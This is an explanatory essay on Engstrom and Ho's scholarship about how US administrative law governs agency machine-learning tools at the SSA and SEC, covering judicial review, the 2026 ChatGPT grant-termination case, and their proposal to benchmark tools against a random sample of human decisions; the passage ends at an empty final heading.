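# Daniel Ho's scholarship on algorithmic accountability in administrative law

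## Administrative law and the agency algorithms studied in 2019 and 2020

Daniel E. Ho, a professor of law and political science at Stanford, directs the university's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) and writes about how U.S. administrative law should govern agencies that use machine learning. David Freeman Engstrom, also a Stanford law professor, is Ho's co-author on the two 2020 works that laid the foundation for that scholarship.

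### The law that binds agencies

Congress writes statutes in broad terms and leaves federal agencies to carry them out. Through rulemaking, agencies issue general standards, such as the criteria for a disability. They also adjudicate, applying those standards to individual claims, and enforce, choosing which firms or people to inspect, investigate or sue. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how agencies make rules and decide cases, and how courts review their actions.

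An agency issuing a legislative rule, which binds the public, must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and explain the final version. This process is called notice and comment. Where a statute requires a formal hearing, an administrative law judge (ALJ) usually presides. The ALJ is an agency official who works apart from the agency's investigators and decides only on the evidence in the record. Enforcement involves much less procedure, because no agency can pursue every violator and officials must choose which ones to pursue.

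Agencies must also give reasons. The APA requires a formal decision to state its findings and the basis for them, and under arbitrary-and-capricious review a court sets aside agency action that lacks a reasoned basis. The court examines whether the agency looked at the relevant facts and connected them rationally to the result, not whether the court would have made the same choice. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) start from the conflict between this duty and the most advanced machine-learning models, whose outputs often cannot be explained even by the engineers who built them.

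The Constitution, which takes precedence over the statute, guarantees procedural due process, the right to fair procedure before government takes away liberty or property, including many public benefits. To decide how much procedure is enough, courts use the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a Supreme Court case about the ending of disability benefits. They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure together with the value of any added safeguard, and the government's interest, including cost. A disability claimant's private interest is large, but adding procedure to hundreds of thousands of hearings a year would also be expensive. Much therefore depends on how often the existing procedure gets cases wrong, which is a question of fact. Engstrom and Ho take up a difficulty with the test that the law professor Danielle Citron noticed.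 The test concerns a single case, while an algorithm operates on thousands, so a safeguard that seems too expensive for one claimant may be cheap when the agency spreads its cost over all of them.

### The survey of 142 agencies

Before 2020, few people outside the agencies knew which algorithms the agencies were using. The office of the chair of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, commissioned a study to find out. Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020) reported the results in *Government by Algorithm*. The other two lead authors were Catherine Sharkey of New York University and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court.

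The team began with a directory of roughly 300 agencies and excluded those with fewer than 400 employees and those in military or intelligence work, which left 142. From January to August 2019 they searched the web agency by agency, checking press releases, congressional testimony, official reports and academic studies for signs of machine learning in a core agency function. They counted only systems that learn from data, not software that applies hand-written rules.

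They found such signs at 64 agencies, or 45%, and 157 uses in all. The count included plans and pilots, and agencies had fully deployed only 53 of the uses. Agency staff had built 84 of the 157 themselves, which surprised the researchers because the literature had concentrated on algorithms that governments buy from contractors. Computer scientists on the team then graded the uses for technical sophistication, with simple logistic regression near the bottom and deep learning near the top. They rated only 12% as high, partly because the public documents gave too little detail to grade 61% of the uses. Among those they could grade, 31% rated high. The 61% is probably more troubling for a lawyer, because a person harmed by one of those systems could not have learned from public sources what kind of model it was.

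Federal use of AI has grown a great deal since then. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) lists 3,611 uses across 56 reporting agencies in 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier. But agencies now have to report their own uses, so the increase from 157 to 3,611 reflects both real growth and fuller counting.

Public documents rarely show how a tool works, so the team also interviewed officials and wrote case studies. Ho and Derin McLeod wrote the case study on the Social Security Administration (SSA), and Engstrom wrote the one on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The 2020 article builds on these two studies. The descriptions that follow cover the systems as they stood in about 2019.

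### Disability claims at the Social Security Administration

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to people whose medical condition keeps them from working. State examiners make the first decision. A claimant who loses can ask for reconsideration, then a hearing before an administrative law judge, and finally review by the agency's Appeals Council. In 2016, the SSA received more than 2.5 million claims and almost 700,000 appeals to the hearing level. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), 1,122,014 hearings were pending at the end of fiscal year 2016, and hearings took an average of 543 days.

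Decisions were inconsistent as well as slow. Engstrom and Ho plotted the award rate of every ALJ for 2018 and found that one judge granted 8% of claims while another in the same region granted 98%. Offices assign cases to their judges at random, so judges in the same office should see similar claimants, but the spread in award rates was far wider than chance would produce. Earlier attempts to narrow it by supervising judges more closely had conflicted with the APA's protection of their independence.

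The Appeals Council's staff built the first tool, a clustering model that grouped similar cases by the claimant's age, impairments and state of origin. They built it because a disability decision can follow any of about 2,000 paths through the agency's rules, and random assignment made adjudicators switch between different areas of law from case to case. Labor-management concerns ruled out giving adjudicators different kinds of dockets, so each kept the same cases as before and received only a suggested order for working through them.

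Engstrom and Ho write that the agency reported a 7% gain in productivity and a 12.5% fall in errors from the pilot. Engstrom and colleagues, writing about the same tool a few months earlier, give a 12% cut in processing time and a 7.5% fall in the number of cases that appeals judges sent back to staff. The figures are similar enough to suggest that one version swapped them, and the agency did not explain how it had calculated either. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, say the project ran "for a limited time".

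Quick Disability Determination (QDD) screens new applications. A model trained on past decisions picks out claims that look likely to succeed and whose medical evidence is easy to obtain, and state examiners take those first. In 2010 the agency revised its rules to let examiners grant these claims without consulting a medical expert, though they still had to consult one before denying a claim. This change favored claimants, but it was temporary and had ended by late 2018. If the model misses a deserving applicant, that person waits longer but does not lose benefits. Engstrom and Ho raise one distributive concern, which is that QDD covers only electronic applications, and the people who file them may differ from those who file on paper.

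The SSA tried something similar for cases awaiting a hearing, moving likely grants up the queue without showing adjudicators the scores. The model overpredicted full grants, marking 10% of cases as likely full grants when the average rate was between 2.5% and 3%.

Insight, the most ambitious of the tools, checks the text of decisions for mistakes. Its principal developer was Kurt Glaze, an SSA attorney who had turned to programming. The software extracts the findings from a decision, compares them with the agency's records and rules, and raises any of about 30 "quality flags". A flag might mean that the decision cites a regulation that does not exist, or that the physical capacity the judge found does not match the demands that a 1991 Labor Department catalog of occupations lists for a job the judge thinks the claimant could do. Some flags use fixed rules and others use statistical classifiers,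 and the developers included a flag only if it was more than 80% accurate. Hearing offices run Insight on draft decisions, and appeals staff run it on issued ones.

### Why the reported gains are hard to credit

Analysts who used Insight did better than those who didn't in a study by the Appeals Council's office, which covered about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which all the office's analysts could use the software. The SSA Office of the Inspector General reported that reviewers returned 12.6% of users' cases for further work, compared with 21.5% of non-users' cases, and that users took 4.7 fewer days per case.

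But the analysts had chosen whether to use Insight. If the more diligent ones were also quicker to try new software, reviewers would have returned fewer of their cases even without Insight, and a comparison of users with non-users would wrongly attribute that difference to the software. The clustering pilot has the same flaw, since branch chiefs decided whether to take part, and the willing ones may already have been working on quality in other ways. The cases handled with Insight may also have differed from the others, because as of late 2018 staff were not running it on partially favorable decisions or dismissals.

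Whether the tools helped, and by how much, remains unknown, which is why Engstrom and Ho went on to propose testing algorithms against a random sample of cases. Compulsory use could have made the benefit a little easier to measure, because it removes the choice that distorts the comparison, and hearing offices did require their decision writers to run Insight on fully favorable decisions. But the agency tracked so little during that rollout that the inspector general could not determine whether drafts had improved or whether the Appeals Council was sending fewer cases back. Three years later, Glaze and colleagues still described formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy as limited. That concession carries some weight because two of the four authors were Glaze and Gerald Ray, the official who had sponsored the agency's early work on such tools.

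Jerry Mashaw, a legal scholar who documented the inconsistency of disability decisions in the 1970s, has pointed out that mass adjudication has no objective outside standard for a correct decision. Even a perfect experiment would not solve this harder problem. A fall in returned cases shows that analysts and their reviewers agree more often, but not that the right people are getting benefits.

Engstrom and Ho also worry about automation bias, people's tendency to defer too readily to machines. A judge with a good search tool may stop reading the whole record, and one who starts from a machine-written draft may simply sign it. Judges would presumably vary in their willingness to overrule the software, which would recreate the old disparity between them. These concerns were forecasts based on research on automation elsewhere, and no one had measured such effects at the SSA. Insight's interface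 displays a reminder that a flag is only a starting point for staff's own analysis, and the software doesn't recommend outcomes. In the inspector general's survey, a fifth of respondents thought the flags inaccurate, so at least some were not simply deferring.

QDD and Insight both continued after the study. The Social Security Administration (2024) listed them in an inventory it posted in January 2024. The agency's current overview page, *Super intelligence at Social Security* ("super intelligence" is its current term for AI), links to a newer inventory but does not name individual tools.

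### Choosing targets at the Securities and Exchange Commission

The SEC polices the securities markets, but it has difficulty finding violations. It oversees more than 13,200 investment advisers and thousands of funds, brokers and listed companies, too many for its staff to examine closely.

Two of its tools look for insider trading, which is trading on important information that the public does not have. ARTEMIS (the Advanced Relational Trading Enforcement Metrics Investigation System) concentrates on repeat offenders and ATLAS (the Abnormal Trading and Link Analysis System) on first-time offenders. Both depend on staff to begin a case. In the ARTEMIS process, software first sorts the notices companies must file about important events, such as a merger or the dismissal of a chief executive, and marks those that may deserve attention. An examiner then decides whether the trading around an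 event looks suspicious. If it does, staff send brokers a "bluesheet" request for detailed records of who traded and when. ARTEMIS and ATLAS analyze the data only after this step.

ARTEMIS and ATLAS both need a way to recognize insider trading, but the SEC has few reliable examples of it. ARTEMIS instead searches for anomalies, trades that do not fit the pattern of the rest. ATLAS's developers split traders into those who lost money on a trade and those who made money, and trained the model on the losers, who presumably had no inside tip. They then applied it to the winners. Winners who were merely lucky or skillful should behave like the losers, so the model treats those who behave differently as suspicious.

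Engstrom and colleagues report that when SEC staff tried ATLAS on past cases, it identified all or nearly all of the proven insider trading. The result is encouraging, but a test on proven cases does not measure how many innocent traders the model would flag, or how many guilty ones it would miss because nobody had ever caught anyone like them.

The third tool scores investment advisers. Advisers describe their business, fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary history in a disclosure called Form ADV, much of it in ordinary prose. Software extracts the text and groups it by topic. A second model, trained on the filings of advisers whom staff had referred to the enforcement division, then rates each current adviser as high, medium or low risk.

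The danger here comes from the training data. Suppose examiners have long focused on one type of adviser and overlooked another. The overlooked type will seldom appear among past referrals, so the model will learn to score it as safe, staff will examine it less, and the next round of training data will contain even fewer of its violations. Engstrom and Ho compare this with predictive policing, where a model directs patrols to a neighborhood, the patrols make arrests there, and the model, retrained on those arrests, directs more patrols there, whatever the true crime rate. ARTEMIS and ATLAS could have a similar problem, because they compare new trades only with records from earlier bluesheet requests, which enforcement staff made on hunches.

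The Internal Revenue Service has dealt with this by auditing some taxpayers at random, which turns up violations that nobody was looking for. The SEC had no such data. In 2016 it had approved a plan for a consolidated record of all trading in US stocks and options. That record would provide more trades to compare, but it would not show which of them were illegal. Wrongdoers also change their methods once enforcement begins, so even a well-trained model becomes less accurate over time.

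It is harder to tell whether the SEC still runs its three tools than whether the SSA still runs its own. The SEC's overview page (SEC, 2024) points to a repository of the agency's uses for 2025 but does not mention ARTEMIS, ATLAS or the scoring of advisers.

The SEC study also found a source of accountability that legal scholars had barely considered. Enforcement staff could ignore the tools, so the agency's technologists had to persuade staff to use them. A "high risk" label alone was not enough when an adviser had dozens of pages of disclosures. Staff wanted to know which passage had triggered the score, and why. Their demands pushed the developers toward models that could explain their scores, and staff came to receive high-risk ratings along with the weight the model had given each feature. Engstrom and Ho call this "internal" due process, to distinguish it from the kind that judges enforce.

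The idea that staff can press developers for explanations because they are free to ignore the tools is attractive but fragile. Managers could make the tools compulsory at any time, as the SSA had already done with Insight for some decisions, and developers would then have less reason to explain them. There is also a trade-off, because the freedom that gives staff this leverage made Insight's results hard to interpret. At the SEC, the explanation goes to staff, and an adviser whom the model has marked as high risk gains no right to see it and would have to seek that right in the courts.

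## Why the 2020 article expected little from judicial review and rulemaking

Before 2020, most legal scholars who wrote about government algorithms looked to the Constitution, especially due process and equal protection. Engstrom and Ho expected administrative law to matter more, partly because courts avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on other grounds. But they expected administrative law to work badly, because existing doctrine would let courts review some algorithms and not others, often for reasons unrelated to the tool. Interviews for the 2020 study indicated that some officials, apparently aware of this, had chosen pilot projects that courts were unlikely to examine.

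### A claimant passed over for quick approval

Claimants approved early through Quick Disability Determination (QDD) have no reason to complain. Those not selected for it wait in the ordinary queue, and their legal position depends on the outcome of their claims.

If the SSA issues a final denial, the claimant can seek review in federal court. The court will probably treat a mistake about the queue as harmless unless it affected the result. In *Webb v. Colvin* (2013), an ALJ had misread the agency's manual and refused to consider speeding up a case. A federal court in Texas rejected the complaint because the refusal had not changed the decision on benefits. A claimant who has lost will also want to challenge the denial rather than the algorithm.

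A claimant who eventually wins has a better case, because the model was probably wrong about that person. The SSA pays benefits for the missed months, but the claimant may have had to borrow or go without in the meantime. Engstrom and Ho think this hardship might be enough for standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show a real injury.

The claimant would then have to show that the agency had broken the law, and the *Mathews* test offers little help. A court may not give much weight to the private interest, which is only in receiving money sooner. The added safeguard, a chance to probe the algorithm, would require experts at hearings, and the government would have to offer it to every applicant. One such hearing might expose a flaw that affected thousands of people, but no single claimant has much reason to pay for it. (Ho and other co-authors found the test much more helpful in 2025.)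 The claimant could still argue under the APA that the tool was arbitrary and capricious, but would need information about it that is hard to get.

### Someone who wants the agency to act

Suppose an investor believes that an adviser is cheating clients, but the SEC's model has scored that adviser as low risk. The investor will find it very hard to make the SEC investigate, because courts presume that they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. The Supreme Court set out that presumption in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), after prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of unapproved drugs in executions.

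Courts make an exception where Congress has ordered an agency to enforce a statute and has supplied a standard for doing so, as the Supreme Court found in *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975). A court could then require the agency to explain how its algorithm works, perhaps down to the exact specification. But few statutes are written this way. A court may also step in when an agency has abandoned enforcement altogether, but an agency that uses an algorithm only to narrow its list of targets is still enforcing the law.

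Lower courts have found other ways around *Chaney*. Some allow review when an agency has bound itself through its own guidelines, while others require a legislative rule. The stricter view adds little, because a tool adopted by legislative rule would already have gone through notice and comment. Some courts will also review a general enforcement policy, though not a single enforcement decision. The Supreme Court has limited that approach by rejecting broad challenges to how an agency runs a program.

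Engstrom and Ho also suggest a more speculative argument, which depends on why *Chaney* protects agencies. If it does so because officials know better than judges how to use scarce resources, an algorithm changes nothing. But the Court also observed that a failure to act often gives judges nothing definite to examine. An algorithm might give them something, because its developers must state its goal mathematically. A complex model that reads disclosure documents, however, may be harder to follow than the judgment of an experienced investigator. Courts could then review only the tools they can understand, which would give an agency that wanted to avoid review a reason to choose an opaque one. This is a possible reading of *Chaney*, and the article cites no court that has applied it to an algorithm.

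The investor's position has since become harder. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states had no standing to challenge federal priorities for immigration arrests. A challenger may now lose on standing before a court considers *Chaney*.

### A firm the algorithm selected

Even a firm under investigation, which the government is acting against directly, must wait to challenge the use of an algorithm to select it. In *FTC v. Standard Oil of California* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a firm cannot go to court merely because an agency has issued a complaint against it, since the complaint is not a final action. The firm must defend itself until the agency's case ends, when the APA allows a court to review the earlier steps, including the algorithm's use.

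By the time the case is decided, a flaw in how the firm was selected hardly matters. If the firm wins, it has no further remedy, because courts do not count the cost of defending a case as a legal injury. If it loses, the violation has been proved, and a court can dismiss the flaw as harmless. A firm that complains of being singled out while worse offenders go unpunished will also fail unless it can prove something like racial bias.

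In *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed targets to go to court early, despite *Standard Oil*, with a narrow set of claims that an agency's structure is unconstitutional. A firm's complaint about how software ranked it is not such a claim, so the 2020 analysis probably still holds.

### When an algorithm counts as a rule

Opponents of a tool could try to stop it earlier by arguing that the agency adopted a legislative rule without notice and comment. To decide whether a policy is such a rule, courts consider whether it binds the agency's staff, whether it substantially changes people's rights, and how much it adds to existing law. Judges have complained that these tests are unclear.

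In *McLouth Steel v. Thomas* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington considered a model that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to estimate hazardous-waste levels at a company. The EPA saw the model as one tool among many that did not decide cases by itself. The court agreed that officials kept some discretion but still held that the model was a legislative rule. In 2007 the same court considered agreements in which the EPA promised not to sue livestock operations while it worked out how to measure their emissions. Those agreements left officials almost no discretion, yet the court held that they were not a legislative rule. Keeping a human in the process therefore does not settle whether an agency needed notice and comment.

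QDD did go through notice and comment, because the SSA had to amend its procedural rules to introduce it. The agency told the public only that a model would consider factors such as medical history and treatment, and would pick out claims with a high probability of success. Engstrom and Ho find it unclear whether the law required more detail. The model's cutoff determines which claims go to the quick-approval team, and an early grant makes a real difference to the claimant. But examiners still make the decision, and the conditions for benefits stay the same.

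A legislative rule may also be open to challenge before an agency applies it to anyone. The challenger must raise a question fit for a court and show hardship from waiting. Hardship is easier to show in industries such as pharmaceuticals, where even an accusation can ruin a company's reputation. Courts could therefore treat two similar algorithms differently because of the businesses they monitor.

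Requiring notice and comment for every algorithm could remove the uncertainty, but Engstrom and Ho oppose this. The SSA's clustering tool, for example, only changed the order in which staff worked through their cases, which is an internal matter. Notice and comment is also slow, and they worry that it would keep agencies even further behind the private sector in technology. Another possible reason for doubt is that the public had a chance to comment on the QDD model and still learned almost nothing about how it worked.

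### What a court would be able to see

A challenger who overcame these obstacles would still need to find out what the algorithm does. Trade secrecy may protect code that a contractor built, and the Freedom of Information Act may let an agency withhold code it built for enforcement. Code is also of limited use without the data behind it. A face-recognition program's code can look flawless even if the program does badly on darker-skinned people because the training images included too few of them. For disability claims, the Privacy Act protects the individual records that would reveal such a problem.

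Code can be hard to check even when it is disclosed, as in *Ledgerwood*, a suit by disabled Medicaid recipients in Arkansas. Nurses decided how many hours of home care each person needed until the state replaced their judgment with an algorithm. The Regulatory Review's *AI as 'Arbitrary' Intelligence* recounts that the algorithm cut an amputee's hours because the patient had no "foot problems". Kevin De Liban, the recipients' legal aid lawyer, obtained the algorithm as a 21-page printout that was extremely difficult to check. In 2018 a state court stopped the agency from using the algorithm, but only because the state had failed to notify people of the change.

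The recipients won in *Ledgerwood*, but the court did not decide whether the algorithm allocated care correctly, so a state that gave proper notice could presumably have adopted the same formula. Engstrom and Ho take the case as evidence that courts and litigants lack the capacity to examine such tools. They add that a court hearing one person's case usually corrects the error only in that case, so the same error may remain in thousands of others.

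A model may also change before anyone finishes examining it. The SEC's adviser model, for example, can change with each new referral to the enforcement division. The public may comment on a different version from the one the agency later uses, and an error may disappear before a court can review it. Even with a fixed model and full access to its code, a judge may be unable to tell why it gave a particular score. But if the agency published everything about the model, a sophisticated firm could learn to word its disclosures so that the model rates it as safe.

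Finally, the code does not show how people use the results. If busy judges accepted the software's suggestions, award rates would become more uniform, and the agency could present that uniformity as progress against arbitrary decisions. This may be the hardest problem for a court, since the record would look the same whether or not the judge had thought about the case.

### A more confident reading of the same law

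Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks existing administrative law can accommodate automation. Courts have never required agencies to explain every detail of a decision. An official who fines a food company for storing food at the wrong temperature has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but does not have to explain how it works. In Coglianese's view, an agency could defend an algorithm in much the same way, by describing its purpose and general design and showing that it performs at least as well as the process it replaced.

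Coglianese relies on the Supreme Court's practice of deferring to agencies on technical predictions. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, but not to their technical predictions. Coglianese also sees automation as serving one of administrative law's main aims, controlling the discretion of individual officials.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Coglianese mostly asks whether an agency could win in court, while Engstrom and Ho ask whether anyone could take it to court and what the judge would learn. Coglianese's defense also depends on comparing automation with the earlier process, which the 2020 research found agencies had seldom done properly. For example, the SSA's figures came from staff who had chosen to use the tools, and Engstrom and Ho knew of no serious attempt to compare the SEC's adviser scores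 with investigators' independent judgments. Existing law may well be able to accommodate automation, but so far it has largely left agencies' use of it unregulated.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

A 2026 case tested these expectations on a very different kind of tool. In April 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit set up to cut spending, ended more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) held that the terminations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them.

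NEH staff had already rated the grants by their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, then looked for more grants to cancel among those marked as unrelated. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT would interpret it. One of the projects it classified as DEI was a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. Fox added these results to the lists of grants to cancel. The NEH's acting chairman, whose name appeared on the termination letters, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT.

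The government argued that ChatGPT's answers had only provided context. Judge McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. McMahon held that the classifications "are the Government's own for constitutional purposes" (quoted in Ascher, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, 2026) and permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations (Bloomberg Government, *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*, 2026). The case is now before the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit (Constitutional Accountability Center, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*).

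Engstrom and Ho had expected administrative law to be used before the Constitution, but the opposite happened here. The plaintiffs had also sued under the APA, but McMahon left those claims undecided because two Supreme Court emergency orders in 2025 had suggested that such challenges to canceled grants belong in a separate court for money claims. The result still fits the article's wider argument, since a question of jurisdiction kept the judge from applying the APA to an agency's use of AI.

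The APA did help bring the use of ChatGPT to light, because it requires courts to review an agency's action on the whole record of what the decision-makers considered. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. After McMahon found this record incomplete and ordered more, the government produced about 3,700 further documents, including material on how Fox had used ChatGPT. A plaintiff whose case gets far enough can therefore overcome some of the secrecy that Engstrom and Ho described.

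But this algorithm was unusually easy to judge. Fox had written the question in plain English, so McMahon could see what was wrong with it without measuring ChatGPT's accuracy or studying its code. If a model learned from old case files to disfavor some group, there would be no such sentence for a judge to read. The ruling makes it hard for an agency to blame its software, but it gives courts little help in judging a tool like QDD.

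### Whether a language model can supply the reasons

The SSA and SEC tools produced scores and flags, and officials still had to explain their decisions. A language model can also write the explanation. In 2025 DOGE proposed using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations. The AI's work would include research, drafting and analyzing public comments. Lawyers have since argued over whether such a process could satisfy the APA's requirement that agencies give reasons for their decisions.

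Ascher and Lewis, of the advocacy group Governing for Impact, argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that an agency could not use AI to write a rule if officials merely approved the results. Some of their objections concern reliability. A model may generate false information, echo its user's views too readily, or lose track of a long record, and a rule based on such errors could be arbitrary and capricious. The agency would also have to justify its choice of model and show how it checked the output, as courts already require for mathematical models.

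Ascher and Lewis's other argument is more durable because it would apply even to a model that made no mistakes. The APA requires an agency to consider the material before it and respond to significant comments, and they read this as a duty for officials to do some of the thinking. DOGE's plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each proposal to remove a rule, and they doubt that this would count as consideration.

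The Regulatory Review commentary adds that a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Courts already object when officials give a false reason to hide the real one. A machine-written reason could mislead even if nobody intended to deceive, and the official who signed it might not know it was wrong.

In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude of Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy organization, want courts to apply more scrutiny when Congress has left an agency many value judgments to make, when AI drafts or analyzes policy rather than finding documents, and when people's rights or safety are at stake. Under this approach, an agency could use a model to summarize a record with little difficulty, but would have much more to justify if it used the model to write the rule.

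Few people openly defend a process with almost no human involvement. Ascher and Lewis quote DOGE's former general counsel as writing that human lawyers and policy experts must still do substantial work. The practical dispute is therefore about how much work is enough and how a court could tell whether anyone did it. An official's signature doesn't show whether the work took 12 minutes or 12 days, so a plaintiff would need evidence from inside the agency, such as the drafts, the prompts and the time staff spent on them.

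## The 2020 proposal to test algorithms against a random sample of human decisions

To make up for the weakness of existing law, Engstrom and Ho considered changing the APA and creating an oversight board inside each agency. They thought each would help but would leave overseers without evidence of how an algorithm affected decisions in practice. They proposed a way to collect that evidence.

### Changing the APA or adding a board

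Engstrom and Ho would not require notice and comment for every algorithm, but they suggest factors for deciding when to require it. The need is smaller where officials still use their own judgment and have the time and independence to disagree with the tool. This depends partly on the cutoff score above which a case goes to a human reviewer. A low cutoff sends reviewers many false alarms, while a high one leaves most cases unreviewed. The right level depends on which mistake does more harm, and they think public comment would be most useful on that choice. They also see more need for comment when a tool favors some groups over others, and more in adjudication than in enforcement, because claimants benefit from knowing the criteria but violators could use them to avoid detection. Engstrom and Ho concede that these factors leave many cases unclear.

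Engstrom and Ho would also widen judicial review. If Insight misread one kind of limitation, such as poor balance in people with chronic back pain, a claimant could ask the court to order the software fixed as well as to award benefits. For enforcement tools, Congress or the courts could relax the *Chaney* presumption. More litigation would cause delay, take up staff time and disrupt agencies' priorities. Even with wider review, Engstrom and Ho expect that many bad algorithms would go unchallenged.

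An oversight board would avoid much of that cost. Its members could include senior staff, the agency's evaluation officer, academics and affected groups such as disability advocates, and they would review tools both before and after adoption. They might also notice simpler solutions. For example, agencies were spending heavily on software to extract facts from free text when a standardized form might have collected the same facts more cheaply. But a board takes time and money, and it could occupy the few AI specialists an agency has. It would also know little about how a tool worked from day to day unless someone measured the results.

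### How prospective benchmarking works

Engstrom and Ho call their proposal prospective benchmarking. When an agency adopts a tool, it reserves a random hold-out set of new cases, which some staff decide without the tool while their colleagues use it on the rest. The agency then compares the two groups for accuracy, bias and time spent. If the tool does worse, the agency can correct it, change how staff use it or abandon it.

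Random assignment of cases should make the groups alike on average in everything except use of the tool. The SSA's own studies did not assign cases randomly.

Machine-learning developers already test models on data they held back from training, but that data usually comes from past cases. A benchmark uses new cases, so it can also detect when a model has become less accurate because claimants or firms have changed their behavior.

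The SSA would switch off the Insight software in a random set of cases and compare the decisions with those made while it was on. The SEC would fully investigate some cases without showing investigators the risk scores. It would have to draw that sample from all advisers, including those the model had rated as safe, because it would learn nothing about the violators the model had missed if it sampled only flagged advisers.

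Engstrom and Ho's third example is a Patent and Trademark Office pilot of software that searched for existing logos resembling a new one, a job that examiners did by searching classification codes. An applicant might fool such software by altering an image in ways that a person would not notice. If the office disabled the software for a random set of applications, the examiners reviewing them might find the kinds of conflicts that colleagues using it were missing.

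A benchmark resembles a clinical trial because it measures what happens when people use a tool. In an algorithmic impact assessment, by contrast, officials usually predict a tool's effects before they adopt it, when they have little evidence of how it will work. Canada's government had required these assessments for automated decisions since 2019. Engstrom and Ho compare them to estimating the costs and benefits of a regulation before it takes effect.

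Engstrom and Ho see further uses for the hold-out set. An agency that buys a tool without access to the contractor's code can still require the tool to match the results of unaided staff. Deciding some cases by hand also keeps staff in practice, so the agency does not lose the expertise it would need to change or replace the tool.

### How many cases a test would need

An invented example, not one of Engstrom and Ho's, shows how much sample size matters. Suppose staff decide 5,000 random cases without a tool and another 5,000 with it. Experts who don't know which decisions were made with the tool then review all 10,000 and find errors in 10% of the unaided decisions and 8% of the assisted ones.

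The tool seems to have reduced errors by 2 percentage points, but a different random draw would have given a slightly different result. The usual 95% margin of error for the difference between two rates is

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases in each group. With the same error rates, smaller samples give much less certain answers:

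| Cases in each group | Margin of error | Range for the tool's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | ±1.1 points | 0.9 to 3.1 points fewer errors |
| 500 | ±3.5 points | 5.5 points fewer to 1.5 points more |
| 250 | ±5 points | 7 points fewer to 3 points more |

With 500 cases in each group, the agency could not tell whether the tool had helped. The last row shows why bias is especially hard to measure. If people with a certain impairment make up 5% of claimants, even the larger test would include only about 250 of them in each group. The tool could make decisions worse for them while improving the average, and the agency could easily miss it. To find out, the agency would have to sample extra cases from claimants with that impairment.

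The example also depends on the expert review, because without it the agency would know only that the two groups had different outcomes. Suppose staff granted 45% of claims without the tool and 48% with it. The extra grants might be deserving claims that staff would have denied without the tool, or they might be mistakes that the tool encouraged. Disagreement with a human decision therefore does not by itself show an error. Mashaw's work on disability decisions suggests that no outside measure would settle which decision was right.

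An "error" in the example is a decision that the experts reject, and the experts will sometimes be wrong. Random mistakes would have a limited effect. If the experts misjudged 5% of the decisions in both groups, the measured error rates would be 14% and 12.2%, and the gap would still be 1.8 points. A shared bias is more serious because experts who had come to prefer the kind of decision the tool encourages would favor the assisted group, and adding more cases would not correct this.

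### Objections to reserving cases for people

Engstrom and Ho see a similar problem with the staff who decide the reserved cases. People who have worked with Insight may learn to look for the mistakes it flags and overlook others, even when it is switched off. Decisions made with and without the tool would then look alike, and the agency might conclude that the software was missing nothing. Engstrom and Ho propose including staff who have substantial experience from before the tool was introduced. This becomes harder as those people leave, so an agency that waits too long may be unable to make a good comparison.

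Withholding a useful tool from some claimants may also seem unfair. Engstrom and Ho accept that this objection is strong once an agency has thoroughly validated a tool, but point out that the effects of most new tools are unknown. In the invented example, the 5,000 unaided decisions would contain about 100 more errors than the same number of assisted ones, harming the people affected. But if the tool had raised the error rate by 2 points, an agency using it on 500,000 cases a year would make 10,000 extra errors each year and might never find out.

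The test also takes staff. Engstrom and Ho thought it would be easy to carry out because an agency adopting a tool still has people doing the work by hand. Some agencies may no longer have those people. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that an Agriculture Department technology official called human oversight of AI "untenable." An agency that cannot spare people to check a tool's output will find it even harder to have them decide whole cases without it. The expert review in the example would add work, since someone would have to read 10,000 decisions a second time.

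Finally, the people deciding the reserved cases may care how the test turns out. Staff who fear for their jobs might work unusually hard to make the tool look bad, while those who like it might do the opposite. Engstrom and Ho reply that extra effort could be useful, because careful reviewers will find problems that developers can then teach the software to catch. They also suggest having teams review the cases, since a whole team would find it harder to distort the result. The reply about extra effort is only partly convincing, because unusually careful work may help improve the tool but defeats the purpose of the test, which was to compare the tool with ordinary human decisions.

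Engstrom and Ho did not say how many cases an agency should reserve, how often it should repeat the test after adoption, how it should staff the reviews, or who would decide to revise a tool or stop using it. The last omission may matter most, because a manager who had promoted the tool could ignore a bad result.

### What the government adopted instead

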